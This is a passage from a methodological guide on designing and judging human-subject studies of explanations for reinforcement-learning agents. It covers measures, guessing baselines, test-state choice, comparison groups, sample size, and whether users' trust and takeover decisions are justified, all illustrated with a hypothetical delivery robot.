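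Many of the tests were also weak. According to the same paper, researchers often only asked participants a yes-or-no question about whether something was explainable, or compared their method with an explanation that contained grammatical errors or logical flaws. *A systematic review of human-centered explainability in reinforcement learning* (Moll and Dorsch, 2025) covered work from 2017 to 2025 and found that researchers rarely measured whether explanations improved people's decisions.

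A designer who wants to do better can work in this order:

1. Decide what the user must be able to do after seeing the summary.
2. Write tasks that require it, and settle the right answers.
3. Choose what to compare the summary with.
4. Try the summary and the test on simulated users.
5. Run the study with people, if possible with a second test a day or more later.

### Choosing a measure

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, recommend measuring what people can do with an explanation as well as what they think of it. They point out that an explanation that helps a researcher find faults may not help an ordinary user decide when to trust the agent. The right measure therefore depends on the user's job:

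| What the user has to do | Measure | Score | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next step | Predicted actions | Share correct, in states outside the summary | Whether she knows where the agent is heading |
| Plan around the agent | Predicted routes | Share exactly right, or regret | Why she chose the route |
| Know what the agent is after | Ranking of objectives, or picking its goal from a list | Pairs in the right order, or share correct | How much each objective matters |
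| Choose an agent | Choice between two agents | Share who pick the better one | Whether she could predict either |
| Supervise the agent | Decisions to take over | Failures caught and needless takeovers, counted separately | What she would do in dangers outside the test |
| Work alongside it | The team's results, and how often the two get in each other's way | Points, time or number of conflicts | Whether the explanation made the difference |
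| Use it weeks later | Delayed recall | Any of the above, repeated | What the people who didn't return remember |
| Be willing to use it | Ratings of trust, satisfaction or effort | Questionnaire | Whether she understands anything |

Asking users to rank an agent's objectives can fail to reveal a serious misunderstanding. A user who thinks the delivery robot never enters mud may still correctly rank the stairs as worst, then mud, then an ordinary move. To find her mistake, the designer has to ask her how many extra moves the robot would make to avoid one mud cell.

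Gyevnar and Towers also suggest asking what would have to change for the agent to act differently. At the long detour, for example, the robot would take the dry route if that route were two moves shorter. Someone who can work this out knows where the robot's choice changes. But neither this question nor one about the agent's next action is a useful test if the explanation already gives the answer.

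Questions about the next action are easy to mark, but Gyevnar and Towers doubt their value in tasks with hundreds or thousands of steps. As a compromise, they propose asking about sub-goals, or what the agent is trying to do over its next few actions. For the delivery robot, these would be collecting the parcel and dropping it off. For many agents, nobody has an objective way to determine the true sub-goal, so researchers may have to label the states by hand.

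### Measuring the size of a mistake

Under all-or-nothing scoring, a route through one mud cell is as wrong as a route down the stairs. Regret, the reward lost by taking the predicted route, distinguishes them, because it is 1 for the muddy route at the short detour and 16 for a step onto the stairs.

Regret only measures understanding if the agent takes the best route. Suppose a fault makes the robot turn left at a gate, which adds two moves to its trip. A user who correctly predicts the left turn has a regret of 2, while a user who wrongly predicts the best route has a regret of 0. For an imperfect agent, a better measure is how closely the predicted route matches the one the agent takes, for example the share of steps that match.

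### Lucky guesses

Before interpreting a score, the designer needs to know what people could get by guessing. Take a test of 20 questions with four options each. A person who guesses gets 5 right on average, and the probability of getting 9 or more is

$$P(X \geq 9) = \sum_{k=9}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\,0.25^k\,0.75^{20-k} \approx 0.04$$

A score of 9 is therefore reasonable evidence that one particular person wasn't guessing. If 50 people all guess, though, about two will score 9 or more, so a designer can't pick out the best scorers afterwards and conclude that they understood.

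Group averages vary much less than individual scores. The average of 24 people who all guess would exceed about 5.65 only 5% of the time, so an average of 6 would be good evidence that the group knew something. But the group would still have got 70% of the questions wrong. A result can be significantly better than guessing and still be far too poor for a supervisor to rely on.

### Easy questions

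People can get a good score without understanding the agent, even if they don't guess. Suppose the delivery robot has 100 states. Its action is obvious in 90 of them, and the other 10 involve detours, 5 short and 5 long. The table shows the scores of two users with opposite misconceptions.

| Test states | User who thinks the robot always avoids mud | User who thinks it always makes the fewest moves |
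|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 95% | 95% |
| The 10 detours | 50% | 50% |
| The 5 short detours | 100% | 0% |
| The 5 long detours | 0% | 100% |
| Regret for each error | 1 | 1 |

Both users score 95% overall, but they do no better than chance at the junctions where the robot has a real choice. They need different examples, which only becomes clear when short and long detours are scored separately.

A random test may miss the misconception altogether. If the designer draws 20 of the 100 states at random, the probability that she draws no long detours is

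$$\binom{95}{20}\Big/\binom{100}{20} \approx 0.32$$

In almost a third of such tests, the user who thinks the robot always avoids mud would get a perfect score.

The remedy is to test people on both random and chosen states, as Qian and Unhelkar did with AI Teacher, and to report the scores separately. In a similar test for the delivery robot, the user who expects it to avoid mud would average 9.5 correct answers on ten random states and 5 on the ten detours. A combined score of about 73% would hide the gap between her everyday accuracy and her grasp of the trade-off.

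A test on states drawn at random from a list of all possible states measures $K$, the share of the policy that the user knows. If the states are drawn at random from recorded runs instead, common situations come up more often, so the test measures how often she will be right in practice.

The test should include dangerous states as well as puzzling ones. Suppose one of the 90 obvious states is beside the stairs, and a third user is wrong only about that state. She scores 99%, but her total regret over the 100 states is 16, compared with 5 for each of the other users. Amir and colleagues suggest also measuring accuracy on subsets such as important or common states. In its studies of trust, *xSRL* (2024) explained the agent's behaviour in the states with the highest estimated risk. A designer can select test states the same way, but if the risk estimate is wrong, the test may leave out the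 dangers that the agent overlooks.

### Choosing the comparison

A group that sees no explanation is the first comparison to include. Gyevnar and Towers recommend one in every study because it shows whether people do better or worse than guessing before they learn anything. In Liu and colleagues' Mountain Car study, people without a graph did far worse than guessing, so a researcher who used guessing as the baseline would have misjudged how much the graphs helped.

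More comparisons are needed to find out what caused an improvement. Say the designer wants to test her three examples for the delivery robot: the short detour, the long detour and the stairs. One group sees these, another sees three random states, and a third sees nothing. If the chosen examples are better than nothing but no better than random ones, seeing the robot helped, but the selection made no difference. To claim that her method is an advance, she also needs a group taught with the best existing method.

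All the groups that see examples should have the same display and about the same viewing time. Otherwise, a group that watches clips and reads text may do better just because it spent longer on the task. Cutting the clips to make room for the text avoids this problem and tests the more practical question of which use of five minutes teaches people most. How long people take is still worth recording, but it is a noisy measure. Towers and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.33) between people's total time and their accuracy.

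### Trying the test on simulated users

Simulated users cost little, and the designer knows exactly what they believe. Qian and Unhelkar used them to decide which rival method to test with people.

Tests with simulated users can mislead because the simulated user may be built on the same assumptions as the program that selected the examples. If the program is built on the assumption that people reason about objectives, it will find examples that work well for a simulated user who reasons that way. In Lage and colleagues' grid task, the choice of summary made a large difference to simulated users but almost none to real people.

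It makes sense to test each summary on at least three simulated users: one who learns the way the selector assumes, one who copies the most similar example, and one who misses some of what the summary shows. If only the first improves, the designer should change the summary before recruiting participants.

Simulated users can also expose a poor test. The designer can give a draft of the test to one simulated user who thinks the robot always avoids mud and another who thinks it always makes the fewest moves. If the draft has only obvious states, both will get full marks, and she needs to add states where avoiding mud requires a detour.

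### How many people, and how many comparisons

Many studies are too small to detect anything but a large effect. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) had 38 usable participants, in groups of 14, 14 and 10. The researchers had aimed for 30, partly because similar studies were that size. Afterwards, they calculated that the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.86 standard deviations for one hypothesis and 1.12 for another, and a lower chance of detecting smaller differences.

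To see what this means in practice, we can borrow a figure from Qian and Unhelkar, whose participants' prediction scores had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. With that much variation, 0.86 standard deviations is 18 points. A method that raised scores by 10 points would be well worth having, but a study of this size would probably not detect it. For two separate groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

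$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the difference in standard deviations. This gives an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level. For a difference of 10 points, $d = 10/21 \approx 0.48$, so each group needs about 70 people. If every participant tries all the methods, the study usually needs fewer people, because differences between people matter less. But participants may learn something from one method that helps them with the next, so the order has to vary.

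Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they do find. If a difference must be at least 15 points to reach significance, a true effect of 5 points will appear at least three times its real size whenever the result is significant.

Testing many things at once creates the opposite risk, which is finding effects that don't exist. If a method has no effect and the researchers make 20 independent comparisons, the probability that at least one is significant at the 5% level is $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$. Towers and colleagues tested whether right and wrong answers took different amounts of time for each of their four explanations. They found a difference for one (p = 0.029), and suggest that people who thought longer about the agent's next action were more likely to work out its goal. This result doesn't meet the threshold of 0.0125 set by a simple correction for four comparisons, though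 their suggestion may still be true. The best protection is to name one main measure before collecting data and treat the rest as exploration.

### Problems with the questions and the participants

A researcher who designs a summary and then writes the test may unintentionally favour questions that the summary answers. She can avoid this by fixing a rule for selecting test states before she makes the summary, or by asking someone who has not seen the summary to write the questions. In either case, no state should appear in both the summary and the test.

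A pilot study can show whether the questions are too easy or too hard, since either problem may make a useful method appear to do nothing. Narayan suspects that her participants already did so well with one robot that they had little room to improve, and so badly with the other that they had little room to get worse.

Familiar games cause another problem, because people already have ideas about the characters' goals. In the study by Towers and colleagues, each of the four Pacman goals was correct equally often. But when people saw only a written description of the agent's next action, they picked "survive" 144 times out of 400 and "eat power pills and ghosts" only 59 times. They correctly identified the agent whose goal was to survive 46.5% of the time, well above the 25% expected from guessing. However, someone who picked "survive" 36% of the time regardless of the explanation would be right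 about that agent just as often, so much of this apparent success may have come from a tendency to pick that answer.

One solution is to replace familiar objects with neutral ones, such as the yellow squares that Narayan showed in place of mud. Neutral objects are best for finding out what people learn from the summary itself. Before the robot goes into use, the designer should repeat the test with real mud, since the supervisor will have assumptions about mud when she works with the robot.

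The participants may also differ from the eventual users. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* found that many researchers recruited college students. The participants in the hierarchical-agent study came from the local academic community and rated their familiarity with video games at 8.1 out of 10. Testing with this group may be fine for an explanation aimed at gamers, but it provides little evidence about how well an explanation would work for warehouse staff.

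When some people miss a delayed test, as in Narayan's study, researchers should compare scores on the two tests using only the people who took both, and report how many dropped out of each group.

### Why ratings can't replace predictions

Towers and colleagues asked people how confident they were in each answer and how well each explanation helped them understand the agent's goal. The table combines the "confident" and "very confident" ratings.

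| Explanation | Understanding, as rated by users (1–5) | Confident answers | Confident answers that were right | All answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 3.56 | 68% | 57% | 53.0% |
| Next action in words | 3.50 | 55% | 28% | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 3.23 | 47% | 24% | 22.5% |
| Expected rewards | 3.01 | 45% | 37% | 34.9% |

People rated the video and the next action described in words almost the same, although the video led to nearly twice as many right answers. The expected rewards got the lowest rating but the second-highest accuracy. A developer who chose between these explanations by rating alone would keep the next action described in words and discard the expected rewards.

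Confidence was not much more useful as a sign of understanding. When the explanation gave the next action in words, people were confident in more than half of their answers but were right about as often as if they had guessed. They did no worse when they were unsure (33% right, from only 51 answers). Confidence was a better guide with the video, so how useful it is depends on the explanation.

The survey was short, with four questions per explanation, and some participants said the task or the explanations confused them. But Towers and colleagues see the same mismatch in two earlier studies with different tasks. Similarly, Admoni and colleagues found that a written summary of the short-sighted agent made people more confident without making them significantly more accurate.

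Ratings are still useful because people may not use a summary they find exhausting, however much they would learn from it. Gyevnar and Towers recommend collecting ratings alongside objective scores to see whether people's beliefs match their performance. If beliefs and performance don't match, an explanation can leave people worse off than no explanation, because they may confidently act on a mistake.

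### Testing whether trust is justified

Trust in an agent is different from confidence in an answer, and more trust is not always better. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) tested four separate hypotheses with 70 people: that explanations would help people recognise the causes of an agent's failures, increase their satisfaction, raise their trust and reduce their mental effort. Separating these was sensible, because someone who has just learned why an agent fails may have good reason to trust it less.

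In Huang and colleagues' motorway study, showing people critical states made them more willing to rely on even the weaker driving policy. A designer who measured only this willingness would have counted the explanation as a success.

A better test includes situations in which the agent fails and asks people when they would take over. Suppose the delivery robot has a fault and would fall down the stairs in 4 of 20 situations:

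| | User who never takes over | User who sometimes does |
|---|---|---|
| Falls prevented | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Needless takeovers | 0 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| Right decisions | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Points lost, if a fall costs 16 and a needless takeover 1 | 64 | 19 |

Both users make the right decision 80% of the time, but the second is a much better supervisor. The first would probably give the robot a higher trust rating. Studies should therefore report missed failures and needless takeovers separately. The test must also contain enough failures to measure the difference, because a user who never took over would get a perfect score on a test with none.

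### A checklist for published claims

These questions help to judge a claim that an explanation improves people's understanding of an agent:

1. What did participants have to do? If they only rated the explanation, the result is about preference. If they chose the better of two agents, it says little about predicting either.
2. How well did people do without the explanation? A comparison with guessing is not enough if people start with strong expectations.
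3. Which states did the test include? Look for separate scores on random and chosen states, and for the size of the mistakes.
4. Who chose the questions, and did they do so before making the summary?
5. Did every group have the same viewing time, number of examples and display?
6. How small a difference could the study have detected? "No significant difference" in groups of ten or fifteen people doesn't mean that two methods work equally well.
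7. How many comparisons did the researchers make, and did they name the main one in advance?
8. If the users were simulated, did any of them reason differently from the model that selected the examples?
9. When people became more confident or trusting, did they also become more accurate, and did they still step in when the agent was about to fail?
10. Do the participants and the task resemble the people and the work that the claim is about?
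11. Did anyone test the participants again after a day or more?
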